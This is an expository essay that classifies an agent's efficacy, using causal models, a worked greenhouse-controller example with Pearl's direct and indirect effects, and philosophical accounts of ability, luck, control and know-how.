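# Kinds of efficacy: how an agent's ability to bring about outcomes can be classified

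## What efficacy means and how it can be divided

Efficacy is an agent's ability to make a difference to what happens. The agent can be a person, a company, a bacterium, a chess program or a thermostat, as long as it has more than one option. It influences an outcome if some other choice by the agent would change the outcome or its probability. For a decision to count as a choice, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency using causal models, require only that it could in some sense go either way. The decision can still have causes, and an observer may be able to predict it, so by this standard a thermostat chooses its heater's output.

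An agent has this ability whether or not it uses it. Someone who sits beside a light switch all evening can darken the room even if they never do. The ability also extends to effects that nobody intended. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. Turning on the light is intentional and alerting the burglar is not, and philosophers have argued at length about how the two descriptions relate. For efficacy, it is enough that the burglar would have noticed nothing if the light had stayed off, because that means the person made a difference.

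Efficacy requires more than causation. In a very broad sense, everything acts on everything else, as a falling rock acts on a window. But the rock had no alternative, so we can't compare what happened with the result of a different choice by the rock.

### Apart from goals and supervision

Definitions of AI agents tend to combine several properties. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) reports a general consensus that agency means a capacity to act independently, make decisions and influence the environment in pursuit of goals. That definition includes at least three properties, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of another.

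Efficacy can first be divided by its relation to goals. Suppose Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler, which makes his grass greener, so he has influence over the grass. He also turns it on *because* it makes the grass greener, and would probably leave it off if the grass needed no water. MacDermott and colleagues, who give this example, call this adaptation and consider it the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. A clock timer in his place would make the grass just as green, but it would keep watering if someone replaced the lawn with gravel, so it has influence without adaptation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly holds that a machine may produce elaborate effects without being an agent in the stronger sense, which requires action organized around an aim.

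The reverse case is a completely paralysed person, who may have any number of goals but no way to act on them. MacDermott and colleagues don't call such a person an agent, because they reserve the word for systems that act. In their milder example, Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks and he loses his agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Efficacy likewise always depends on which acts and outcomes are being considered.

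An agent's efficacy is also distinct from how much supervision it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It gives the example of an AI agent whose only tool is a calculator. This agent may run unsupervised in the background all day, but it can still do very little. An agent that has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback has less autonomy but can do far more.

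Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use "efficacy" in a sense close to the one here in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They treat it as one of four properties of AI agents, alongside autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Of the four systems they rate, a Waymo self-driving car scores highest on both efficacy and autonomy, but a more autonomous system does not always have more efficacy. They rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but below it on efficacy, because AlphaGo's moves change nothing outside a game of Go, while a chatbot's answers reach people who may act on them.

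The separation is imperfect. If a user must approve each action and sometimes refuses, the agent can no longer bring about the result on its own and can only influence it through the user. Supervision can therefore change what kind of efficacy an agent has, even when its tools stay the same.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also include perception in efficacy, which they define as the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. Yet they assign zero efficacy to a system that can only observe, whatever its environment. Perception alone, then, does not affect the environment, but it lets an agent tell situations apart and act differently in each. That ability deserves a separate question.

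### A greenhouse

A greenhouse controller can illustrate all the distinctions. It opens and shuts a roof vent with its own motor. It can send a message asking a gardener to water the plants, but the gardener might not do it. It reads a thermometer each morning. It cannot change the weather.

Suppose that half of all days are sunny and half overcast, and that the morning reading is always "warm" on a sunny day and "cool" on an overcast one. The afternoon temperature depends on the weather and the vent:

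| | Vent shut | Vent open |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 34 °C | 26 °C |
| Overcast | 20 °C | 15 °C |

Suppose also that the gardener waters on 70% of days when a message arrives and on 20% of days when none does, whatever the weather. These numbers are invented, and a real greenhouse would be more complicated.

### Worlds, policies, graphs and interventions

A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* explains that something is possible if and only if it is true in at least one such world. In the greenhouse, each world is a combination of the weather, the vent, the message and the watering. Each of these has two options, so there are sixteen worlds. The thermometer reading and the afternoon temperature follow from the other facts. An outcome is a set of worlds. For example, "The house stays below 30 °C" is the set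 of twelve worlds that leaves out the four with sun and a shut vent.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it can tell apart. The controller can tell "warm" from "cool", so it has four policies for the vent alone: always open, always shut, open when warm and shut when cool, or shut when warm and open when cool. If it also decides about the message, it has four possible acts for each of the two readings, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 policies.

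A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the greenhouse, arrows run from the weather to the reading, from the reading to the vent and to the message, from the message to the watering, and from both the weather and the vent to the afternoon temperature. No arrow runs into the weather, which shows that the controller cannot change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that a cause is direct only relative to the variables chosen for the graph. If we added a variable for the flow of air through the roof, the vent would affect the temperature through that variable instead of directly.

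An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other dependence unchanged. In the graph, this means deleting the arrows that run into the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it do(*X* = *x*), to distinguish it from observing that *X* has the value *x*. Holding a hair dryer to the thermometer performs do(reading = warm), which may well open the vent but doesn't make the sun come out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, any suitably independent causal process counts as an intervention, whether or not a human is involved.

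How far seeing and doing can differ is clear from a worked case in *Causal Models*. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. The bananas do nothing to her head. Still, among the days on which she eats one, a migraine follows with probability of about 0.65, against about 0.12 on the days without, because the banana is a sign of the deficiency. If she intervenes on her own breakfast, the probability is 0.26 either way:

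P(migraine | do(banana)) = P(migraine | do(no banana)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

More exactly, an agent influences an outcome *O* if it has two acts (or two policies) *a* and *b* for which P(*O* | do(*a*)) and P(*O* | do(*b*)) differ. By this definition, Cheryl's breakfast does not influence migraines, but the controller's message does influence watering, since the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2.

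### Six questions about the controller

So far we know only whether the controller influences something, which leaves out most of what anyone would want to know about it. It influences the temperature and the watering, but not the weather.

Efficacy can be divided by whether an agent can bring about an outcome on purpose or only by luck. Suppose the plants need an afternoon between 18 and 28 °C, and someone has removed the thermometer. Each day, one vent setting would keep the greenhouse in range, open if it is sunny and shut if it is overcast. The controller has no way to find out which setting is right, and tossing a coin would get it right on half the days. Intuitions differ on whether the controller is *able* to keep the greenhouse in range. In an example from the philosophy of action, a nephew sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out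 to be the uncle. The nephew has brought about the outcome he was aiming at, but only by coincidence.

Efficacy can be divided by whether an agent produces an effect directly or through another agent's decision. The controller moves the vent with its own motor, but the plants get water only if another agent reads a message and decides to act on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar distinction between an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that can execute transactions worth millions. The same trade may go through in both cases, but when the adviser can only recommend it, a person has the chance to refuse.

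An agent may be able to settle an outcome or only shift its odds. The controller can keep the house below 30 °C in any weather by opening the vent, but it can only make watering more or less likely. An agent that can prevent an outcome may not be able to ensure it. The controller can prevent the house from reaching 30 °C but cannot guarantee that it does, because on an overcast day the house stays below 30 °C even with the vent shut.

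A controller's efficacy depends partly on what it can take into account when it chooses. With the thermometer in place, it can make the vent depend on the weather, but it has no sensor for whether the gardener is at work, so it can't make the message depend on that. The thermometer increases the number of policies available to the controller without changing the motor's strength or how much an open vent cools the house. Without a reading, there are two policies for the vent, always open and always shut, and each leaves the house outside the range of 18 to 28 °C on half the days. With a reading, there are four, and one of them (open when warm, shut when cool) keeps the house within the range every day.

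An agent's apparent effect can differ from its actual effect. Suppose the controller has followed that policy for a year. Opening the vent cools the greenhouse by eight degrees on sunny days and by five on overcast ones. But the records show an afternoon temperature of 26 °C on days with the vent open and 20 °C on days with it shut, so a visitor reading them might conclude that opening the vent heats the greenhouse by six degrees. The days with the vent open were warmer because they were sunny. The watering raises a different doubt. The gardener waters the plants after a message, but on some of those days would have watered them anyway, so the message may not have made a difference on a given day. This doubt is about what the controller did on a particular day, not what it is able to do.

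Efficacy also varies in how much an agent can affect. Eight degrees and a rise of 50 percentage points in the chance of watering are both amounts, but they are in different units, and the example gives no way to tell which is larger. Reach also matters, and it can differ even when the agent is identical. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users through a public interface.

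### Why there is no single ladder

An agent that acts through its own machinery does not necessarily settle outcomes, know more or affect more. The greenhouse example may suggest otherwise, because the controller operates the vent itself and determines the result, while its message goes through someone else and only shifts the odds. But this is an accident of the set-up. If the vent's motor jammed at random on one day in three, the controller would still be acting by its own means but could no longer guarantee the result. The controller would also settle the watering entirely, though through another person, if the gardener watered whenever a message came and never otherwise.

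The amount of influence an agent has is also separate from whether it settles an outcome. Compare the original controller with one that has no vent and sends watering advice to a thousand gardeners, each of whom follows it occasionally. The second controller settles nothing, whereas the original settles something in one greenhouse, but the second may well change more. Which one ranks higher depends on the purpose of the comparison.

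The questions cut across one another, so an agent can be classified along several dimensions at once. These dimensions are not fully independent. An agent with no influence over an outcome cannot control it, and without an effect there is no path to classify. MacDermott and colleagues list eight or more dimensions of agency but leave open whether a basic set of mutually independent ones exists. The greenhouse example does show that a high place on one dimension is a poor guide to an agent's place on the others.

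## Ability, luck and knowing how

A controller that sets its greenhouse's roof vent by coin toss keeps the greenhouse in range on half the days. Whether it is *able* to do so depends on what "able" means. The word has two senses even where luck plays no part. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and a ball has everything she needs to serve. At home without a racket, she is still able to serve in the sense that matters to someone picking a team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the first kind of ability *specific* and the second *general*. The player has both on court, but only the general ability at home.

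Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, repeats the case of Ben, an excellent swimmer who watches a child drown because someone has tied him to a chair. Ben lacks the specific ability to save the child, which is why nobody blames him, but he still has the general ability to swim. Similarly, a blown fuse would take away the greenhouse controller's specific ability to control the temperature but not its general ability. To forecast this afternoon's temperature, we need to know about the fuse, but to decide whether the controller is worth repairing, we need to know what it can do in general.

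When describing a general ability, it is safer to name the conditions it depends on than to appeal to normal conditions. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) takes roughly the second approach, on which someone can make ratatouille in general if they have the specific ability to make it in enough normal situations, where a normal situation includes vegetables and a pan. Kittle objects that some abilities have no normal conditions. Suppose Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. At a metal concert Mary can do it and Marty can't, but nobody could say what the normal conditions for memorising cards are. The rest of this section concerns specific ability, which is the subject of most of the argument about luck.

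### Ability as possibility

On the simplest analysis, an agent is able to do something if it is possible that the agent does it. This is narrower than bare logical possibility. We hold fixed the agent's build and skills, along with the relevant circumstances, and consider every world that fits those facts:

S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one such world.

The greenhouse controller opens the vent in some of these worlds and changes the weather in none, which is the right result.

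In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny raised two difficulties for this analysis, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One is that a hopeless dart player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Whatever actually happens is possible, so the analysis implies that the player does have the ability. A defender can avoid this result by denying that the actual world is always one of the relevant possible worlds.

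Kenny's card case is a problem for the view that ability is possibility, whichever possible worlds we count. Someone with a face-down pack can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black, but they can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. If ability is possibility, then since they can pick a red-or-black card, they pick one in some world that counts. The card in that world is either red or black, so they are able to pick a red card or able to pick a black one. Either way, they have an ability that they seem to lack.

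The logician Mark Brown answered by replacing single worlds with sets of worlds. On his account, an agent can do A if there is a suitable set of worlds in *all* of which the agent does A. Drawing the top card corresponds to a set that contains some worlds where the card is red and some where it is black. The card is red or black in every world in the set, but it isn't red in all of them or black in all of them. The agent therefore has the ability to draw a card that is red or black, but not the ability to draw a red one or the ability to draw a black one, which matches Kenny's pattern. Brown's account is close to the formal notion of ensuring an outcome.

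Another option is to keep single worlds but exclude the improbable ones. Mandelkern and colleagues test this idea on Susie, a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Excluding improbable worlds would correctly make her claim false. But Susie speaks English, so she can also utter the opening sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, even though a child is at least as unlikely to do that as to hit a bullseye. The probability that she will do something is therefore the wrong test of whether she can. The two cases differ in how she would fare if she tried.

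### What would happen if she tried

Under the conditional analysis, which goes back to David Hume, S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to. Susie would produce the sentence if she tried, but it is far from clear that she would hit the bullseye.

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis comes from Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm. In Lehrer's version, someone offers Larry a bowl of red candy. Larry has a pathological aversion to it, perhaps because it reminds him of drops of blood, and he can't bring himself to reach for a piece. The conditional "if he tried to take one, he would" is true if he takes one in the world most like ours in which he tries. In that world he has little or no aversion to the candy, so he takes a piece. The analysis therefore implies that Larry is able to take one. It also implies that a man in a coma is able to go for a walk, because if he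 tried to, he would have to be conscious, and he would succeed.

Other cases count against the analysis because the agent seems able to do something but would not succeed if they tried. J. L. Austin's skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses. It is therefore false that he would have succeeded if he had tried, but many people would still say that he was able to make the shot. A defender of the analysis can reply that he had only the general ability. That reply doesn't help with David, who can breathe normally for the next five minutes but would start breathing oddly if he tried to.

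Mandelkern and colleagues add a difficulty about what an agent cannot avoid. Someone has crossed the wires in John's lift, so the ground-floor button takes him to the basement and the basement button takes him to the ground floor. If "John cannot avoid the basement" means that he would end up there even if he tried not to, it is true, because he would try to avoid the basement by pressing the ground-floor button. By the same reasoning he cannot avoid the ground floor, but he can't be bound to end up in both places.

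### The act conditional analysis

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but separate what the agent tries to do from what the agent thereby does. They start with a set of actions that are *practically available* to the agent. For each one, they ask what would happen if the agent tried to do it:

An agent S can do A if and only if there is a practically available action B such that, if S tried to do B, S would do A.

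An agent cannot avoid doing A if and only if the agent would do A no matter which practically available action they tried to do.

B may be the same action as A or a different one. David can breathe normally because he could try something else, such as working on a paper, and would breathe normally while doing it. The golfer aimed to the left of a tree and missed because a sudden gust caught the ball. He could have tried aiming to the right instead, and that would have worked. John isn't bound to end up on either floor, because he has two buttons that take him to different floors.

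Whether an agent is able to do A now depends on which actions are practically available. As a rule of thumb, Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available if the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it, given the goal of doing A or the goal of not doing A. To decide reasonably, the agent has to know that the action is a way of reaching one of those goals. Phobic Larry couldn't reasonably decide in favour of taking the candy, so that action isn't available to him and he is not able to take it.

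Mandelkern and colleagues include the knowledge requirement to handle a case from Timothy Williamson. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she may press only one. The winning button is the seventh, but she doesn't know that. If pressing the seventh button were available to her, she would be able to win, since she would win if she tried to press it. Mandelkern and colleagues exclude that action because Lizzie doesn't know that it is a way to win. The remaining option is "win the prize" itself, and it isn't settled that she would win if she tried, so they treat the claim that she can win as indeterminate. In a version with higher stakes, the buttons are in a falling aircraft, and one turns on the autopilot while the others ignite the fuel. If Lizzie called out that she could turn on the autopilot, the crew would have good reason to be angry with her later.

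A locked safe has the same structure. Suppose its combination is 417, and a visitor who doesn't know it gets one try. He can dial 417, and doing so would open the safe. But he would mislead people if he said "I can open it", because he doesn't know which number to dial.

Still, a bystander who knew the combination might say that the visitor can open the safe and just has to dial 417. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this as a second, *objective* reading of "can", which takes into account all the relevant facts, whereas the *subjective* reading takes into account only what the agent knows. Even objective ability requires more than possibility. Suppose Smith, an expert, and little Susie are both throwing darts that are slightly heavier than usual, and neither knows it. It is possible for either to hit the bullseye. Only Smith is objectively able to, because he would succeed if he tried to compensate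 for the weight, whereas nothing Susie could try would reliably produce a hit.

The treatment has the awkward consequence that Lizzie can win. She can press each of the hundred buttons, and one of them is the winning button, so she can press the winning button and therefore win. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this inference as valid. They explain resistance to it as the result of a shift in context. Once we ask whether she can press button seven, pressing it becomes her goal, and she certainly knows how to do that. This fits people's tendency to accept the conclusion when they hear the argument. But Lizzie's situation has not changed, so anyone comparing agents should use one description of the situation throughout.

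### Does the analysis assume what it explains?

In *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, Kearl and Wallace describe Mari, who has a phobia of red candy but doesn't know it because her well-meaning therapist has misled her. For all she knows, she can take a piece, and it would be reasonable for her to decide to. So taking the candy is available to her on the subjective reading, and in the nearest world in which she tries, she takes it. But she is as unable to take it as Larry is. Kittle makes the same argument using a version of Larry who is unaware of his phobia.

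Kearl and Wallace grant that the objective reading avoids this trouble, since Mari's phobia is one of the facts, but they object that people exercise some abilities without trying to do anything. A running back in American football goes through a gap in the line as soon as he sees it, and an improvising actor picks up a partner's suggestion without deciding to. Kearl and Wallace think that if we count these people as trying without noticing it, we apply "trying" so broadly that the ability to try no longer explains anything.

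Kittle argues that the extra condition, practical availability, faces a dilemma. In these theories, trying to act is the action itself, described more cautiously, rather than a separate mental event that precedes it. Whether Larry can *try* is therefore just the original question of what Larry can do. If practical availability fails to capture what it is to be able to try, cases like Larry's are a problem again. If it succeeds, it is already an account of ability, and the conditional is unnecessary.

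Mandelkern and colleagues anticipated part of this. They offer their account as an elucidation of ability, not a reduction of it, and they present the knowledge requirement as necessary, not sufficient, for an action to be available. They could therefore exclude Mari's action on other grounds, though they don't say which. Kearl and Wallace accept that a theory of what "can" means may take some abilities for granted, and they criticize those who want it to explain what abilities are. Kittle is stricter, because he thinks even an elucidation has to come from the conditional and not from the condition attached to it.

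The definition of influence in terms of interventions has the same gap. To work out P(*O* | do(*a*)), we delete the arrows that run into the agent's act, and in Larry's case one of those arrows comes from his phobia. The calculation shows that the bowl would hold one piece fewer if Larry took a candy, so he appears to influence how many are left. But it can't show whether Larry is able to take one, which we have to establish first from what we know about him.

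### Success against control

Two principles about ability are each hard to give up. According to the success principle, anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. According to the control principle, people are able to do something only if it is under their control. A fluke satisfies the condition in the success principle and violates the one in the control principle, so they can't both be right. (Nobody thinks that one lucky throw shows a *general* ability.)

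*Abilities and Success* (Boylan) uses darts examples to argue for each side. In the "fluky" case, a terrible player throws a dart and hits the bullseye by luck. Afterwards, it is hard not to infer that he was able to hit it on that throw, because he did. It also sounds incoherent for him to say beforehand, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I might." The success principle explains both observations.

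In the "unreliable" case, the player always hits the board, but he often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and vice versa. Before he throws, he knows that he will hit one half or the other. The success principle implies that he can hit the top or he can hit the bottom, yet he seems entitled to claim neither ability. Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. The dart will certainly land in one of them, so the success principle makes it trivially true that there is some tiny region this poor player can hit, a claim that should be incredible.

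Boylan reconciles the two cases by letting the truth of an ability claim change over time. In his version of the act conditional analysis, a claim of ability is true if some available action *settles* that the agent succeeds, and false if every available action settles that the agent fails. Before the throw, trying to hit the top settles neither success nor failure, so "I can hit the top" is neither true nor false. Once the dart has landed, the outcome is settled, and we can correctly say that the player was able to hit the spot he hit. This matches how people talk, but it is little help to anyone who has to decide before the throw whether to rely on the player.

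In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2023) argues that ability does not require control, although his earlier joint paper had tied the two together. His evidence is how people answer when asked how probable it is that someone will be able to do something. Suppose that Susie hits the bullseye on about one throw in a thousand and will throw at three o'clock. He maintains that the natural answer to "What is the chance that she will be able to hit it?" is 0.1%.

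His next premise is that this answer concerns her ability and not just the hit. If there is only a 50% chance that she will throw, the chance that she *will* hit the bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she *can* stays at 0.1%. He finds the same distinction in Hindi and French, where the form of the verb separates having been able to do something from having done it.

Mandelkern concludes that ability does not require control. Susie certainly has no control over hitting the bullseye, whether control means that her powers guarantee a hit or only that she has a good chance when she tries. If ability required control, the probability that she is able to hit it would therefore be zero, and it isn't. On a subtler view, speaking of someone's ability presupposes control without asserting it. Asking how likely it is that Susie is able to hit the bullseye should then sound defective, like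 asking how likely Liam is to miss *another* rent payment when he has never missed one, but it sounds fine.

He also draws a positive conclusion. In his examples the probability that someone can do a thing is never lower than the probability that they will try and succeed. The success principle would explain this, because no statement is less probable than a statement that entails it. More exactly, the examples fit the equation

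P(S can do A) = P(S does A | S tries to do A).

This gives a probability of 10% for a basketball player who makes a tenth of her free throws, and 50% for Kenny's red card. Kenny held that "she can draw a red card" is false. Mandelkern replies that a false statement of this kind would have probability zero, and that we refuse to assert this one only because we don't know whether it is true.

The evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. It consists of Mandelkern's own judgements, some informal polling and the reports of two informants on Hindi and French. Some examples also don't fit the analysis well. Suppose that Ann has two shuffled decks and may draw one card, without looking, from either. The chance that she can draw a club still seems to be 1/4. But if drawing from each deck counts as a separate available action, the act conditional analysis gives the chance that at least one of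 the two would yield a club, which is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. Mandelkern suspects that people are bad at judging such combined conditionals and that the analysis may be right. That is possible, but the argument relies on people's probability judgements, so dismissing too many of them would undermine it.

*Ability and Possibility* proposes a compromise in which statements of ability are ambiguous, and accidental performance is enough on one reading but not on the other. This would explain why examples never settle the dispute, but it doesn't obviously explain the answer of 0.1%. If the weaker reading requires only that a hit is compatible with Susie's skills and surroundings, she almost certainly has the ability, since a lucky hit clearly is compatible with them.

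A classification of efficacy does not have to settle whether Susie is able to hit a bullseye. She influences whether she hits one, because throwing a dart raises the probability from zero to 0.1%, but she does not control it. Both sides accept these facts and disagree about whether "able" refers to influence or control.

The same probability test helps with machines. Kittle objects to the act conditional analysis on the grounds that people ascribe abilities to things that can't try, such as particle detectors and asteroids. Mandelkern divides these cases. In some, an unnamed person does the trying. If a lift has a 30% chance of snapping its cable under a load of three thousand pounds, the chance that it is able to carry the load is 70%, which is the chance of success if somebody loads it. In others, nobody tries anything, and "able" expresses only possibility, as when an astronomer says that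 a black hole is able to absorb a galaxy.

### Knowing how

Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that it is instead knowing a fact, namely that some way is a way to do it. They pointed to people like a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but could still teach others to. Mandelkern and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that ability requires know-how, at least relative to some description of the situation, but that someone can know how to do something and be physically unable to do it.

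The visitor at the safe has the body but not the knowledge. He knows that some combination opens the safe, but there is no combination that he knows to open it. The difference lies in the order of "knows" and "some". To state it exactly, let *W* be the set of worlds that the agent can't rule out, which for the visitor is a thousand worlds, one for each combination. Then compare:

- ∀*w* ∃*a*: for every world *w* in *W*, there is an act *a* that succeeds in *w*.
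- ∃*a* ∀*w*: there is an act *a* that succeeds in every world *w* in *W*.

If a single act succeeds in every world, then every world has an act that succeeds in it, but the converse is false. For example, if a safe could have any of a thousand combinations, then for each combination some way of turning the dial opens the safe, but no single way works for all thousand.

The greenhouse controller without its thermometer is in the same position, with only two possible worlds, sunny and overcast, which call for different vent settings. Given only the controller's information, either setting has a 50% chance of keeping the house in range, so by the probabilistic definition the controller doesn't even influence whether the house stays in range. But once we specify that the day is sunny, the vent setting determines whether it does. A claim about influence therefore has to state which facts it holds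 fixed, just as a claim about ability does.

Whenever the ∀∃ statement is true, some rule assigns a successful act to each world, such as "open if sunny, shut if overcast". The agent can follow such a rule only if it can tell apart the worlds where the rule requires different acts, as the controller can once it has its thermometer back.

Logics of strategic ability under imperfect information apply the same idea to agents that make a series of moves. They allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same move in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. But an agent can have a successful uniform strategy without knowing how to succeed. "Dial 417" is uniform, because it prescribes the same digits whatever the combination is, and it happens to open this safe. The visitor therefore has a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual situation, but to know how to open the safe,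 he would need one that succeeds from every situation he can't rule out.

A visitor who doesn't know a safe's three-digit combination still knows how to open it if he is allowed any number of tries. He can dial 000, 001, 002 and so on until it opens, which takes less than three hours at ten seconds a try. If the lock seals itself after three wrong tries, his best strategy has a 0.3% chance of success.

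## Direct effects, indirect effects and effects used as means

A visitor opens a safe by turning its dial, and he turns the dial by moving his fingers. Ordinarily he doesn't move his fingers by doing anything else. In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term *basic action* for an action like moving one's fingers, which an agent performs without using another action as a means. Whatever else the visitor does depends on his basic actions and on external conditions, such as a working lock.

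Philosophers disagree about how many actions the visitor performs. Donald Davidson counted only one, the movement of the fingers, and took "turning the dial" and "opening the safe" to describe that movement by its effects. Others count a separate action for each description. The same choice arises in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person moves her head and thereby indicates agreement, or perhaps shakes off an insect. By Davidson's count, opening the safe *is* the visitor's basic action under another description, so we have to specify a description when we ask whether an action is basic. But both sides agree that he opens the safe by turning the dial, and not the other way round.

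### Direct and indirect control

Control can be direct or indirect in much the same way. In the PhilArchive abstract for an encyclopedia entry by Mark Boespflug and Elizabeth Jackson, direct control is the ability to bring something about "just like that", without having to do anything else. Most people can picture a pine tree this way, for example.

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, adopts a more exact condition from Alfred Mele's paper "Direct control":

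If an agent exercises direct control over X, the agent does not control X only by controlling something else that does not include X.

The last few words allow for actions that have parts. Someone who waves controls the motion of their hand by controlling the whole wave, but the control is still direct because the wave includes that motion. The greenhouse controller affects the watering only by sending a message, which does not include the watering, so any control it has over the watering is indirect. Shepherd does not define direct control in terms of basic action because he thinks control is more fundamental and should help to explain what a basic action is.

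Direct control can be unreliable. In a case that Shepherd takes from Mele, Sol has to press one of two keys, and a randomizer occasionally stops a key from going all the way down however hard he presses. So Sol never has complete control over whether the key goes down, but when it does, he has exercised direct control in pressing it.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on how finely we describe the action, just as adding a variable to a causal graph can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. An electrician might say that the controller closes a relay, which sends current to a motor, which turns a gear, which lifts the vent. On that description, the controller moves the vent only by way of the relay. If we always chose the finest description, hardly any effect would be direct, and the gear would be an intermediary just as the gardener is. It is better to name the intermediary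 that matters for the purpose, such as the relay for a mechanic or the gardener for someone who wants to know who could have refused.

Shepherd doubts that it matters much whether an agent's control is direct or takes several steps, if the amount of control is the same. Indirect control is often weaker because extra steps give a process more chances to fail, but it need not be, as the earlier examples of the jamming motor and the perfectly obedient gardener show.

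### Splitting an effect into parts

Causal theorists separate direct from indirect effects by naming a *mediator*, a variable through which an action has some of its effect. Many later writers use the definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001).

Let *X* = 1 if the agent acts and *X* = 0 if it takes the baseline alternative. Let *M* be the mediator and *Y* the outcome. *Y*(1) is the value that *Y* would have under do(*X* = 1), and *M*(1) is the value that *M* would have. *Y*(1, *m*) is the value of *Y* if someone set *X* to 1 and *M* to *m*. E stands for the average over all the circumstances that might obtain. Then:

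- Total effect: TE = E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)]
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(*m*) = E[*Y*(1, *m*)] − E[*Y*(0, *m*)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[*Y*(0, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0)]

The controlled direct effect is the effect of an action when the mediator is held at one fixed value for everybody. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this idea to a 1986 paper by Robins, a biostatistician. To find the natural direct effect, we change the action but leave the mediator at the value it would have had without the action. To find the natural indirect effect, we leave the action at its baseline but give the mediator the value it would have had if the agent had acted. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding the mediator fixed at any value would not stop the action from having its direct effect.

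A new version of the greenhouse can illustrate all four. The controller has two options: open the vent and message the gardener, or do neither. The gardener waters with probability 0.8 if he gets a message and 0.2 if he doesn't. The probability that a plant survives depends on the vent and the water:

| | No water | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Vent shut | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Vent open | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If the controller acts, the plant survives with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If it does nothing, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. The total effect is therefore 0.44.

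There are two controlled direct effects, one for each value of the mediator. Opening the vent raises the chance of survival by 0.1 if the plant gets no water and by 0.3 if it does. The natural direct effect weights these by how often the gardener waters without a message:

NDE = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14.

For the natural indirect effect, the vent stays shut, so water is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The message makes watering more likely by 0.6:

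NIE = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.32, which is 0.12 less than the total effect of 0.44. The difference comes from interaction between the vent and the water. The plant's chance of survival is 0.3 with neither. The vent alone adds 0.1 and water alone adds 0.3, so without interaction the two together would raise it to 0.7. Together they raise it to 0.9, which is 0.2 more. The message raises the probability of watering by 0.6, so the interaction adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average.

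The same numbers come from breaking one part of the system at a time. If somebody unplugs the transmitter, the vent opens but the gardener gets no message. If somebody jams the vent, he gets the message but the vent stays shut. Survival in the four arrangements is:

| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Vent shut | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Vent open | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The natural direct effect is 0.50 − 0.36 and the natural indirect effect is 0.54 − 0.36.

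The baseline determines which part is credited with the interaction. Suppose we start with a controller that acts, then remove one part at a time. Without the message, survival falls from 0.80 to 0.50, a loss of 0.30. With the vent shut, it falls to 0.54, a loss of 0.26. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect measured in one direction plus the loss of the indirect effect measured in the other, and that the same holds with the direct and indirect effects swapped. Here that gives 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.44 and 0.18 + 0.26 = 0.44. The direct share of the controller's effect is therefore 32% by the first calculation and 59% by the second, and nothing in the greenhouse makes either figure the right one. The two calculations would agree in a linear system, where the vent and the water would each add the same amount regardless of the other.

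Interaction can even account for the whole effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets a certain drug, because the drug gives him a headache. The drug cures him, but only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug he would take no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease either, the natural indirect effect is also zero.

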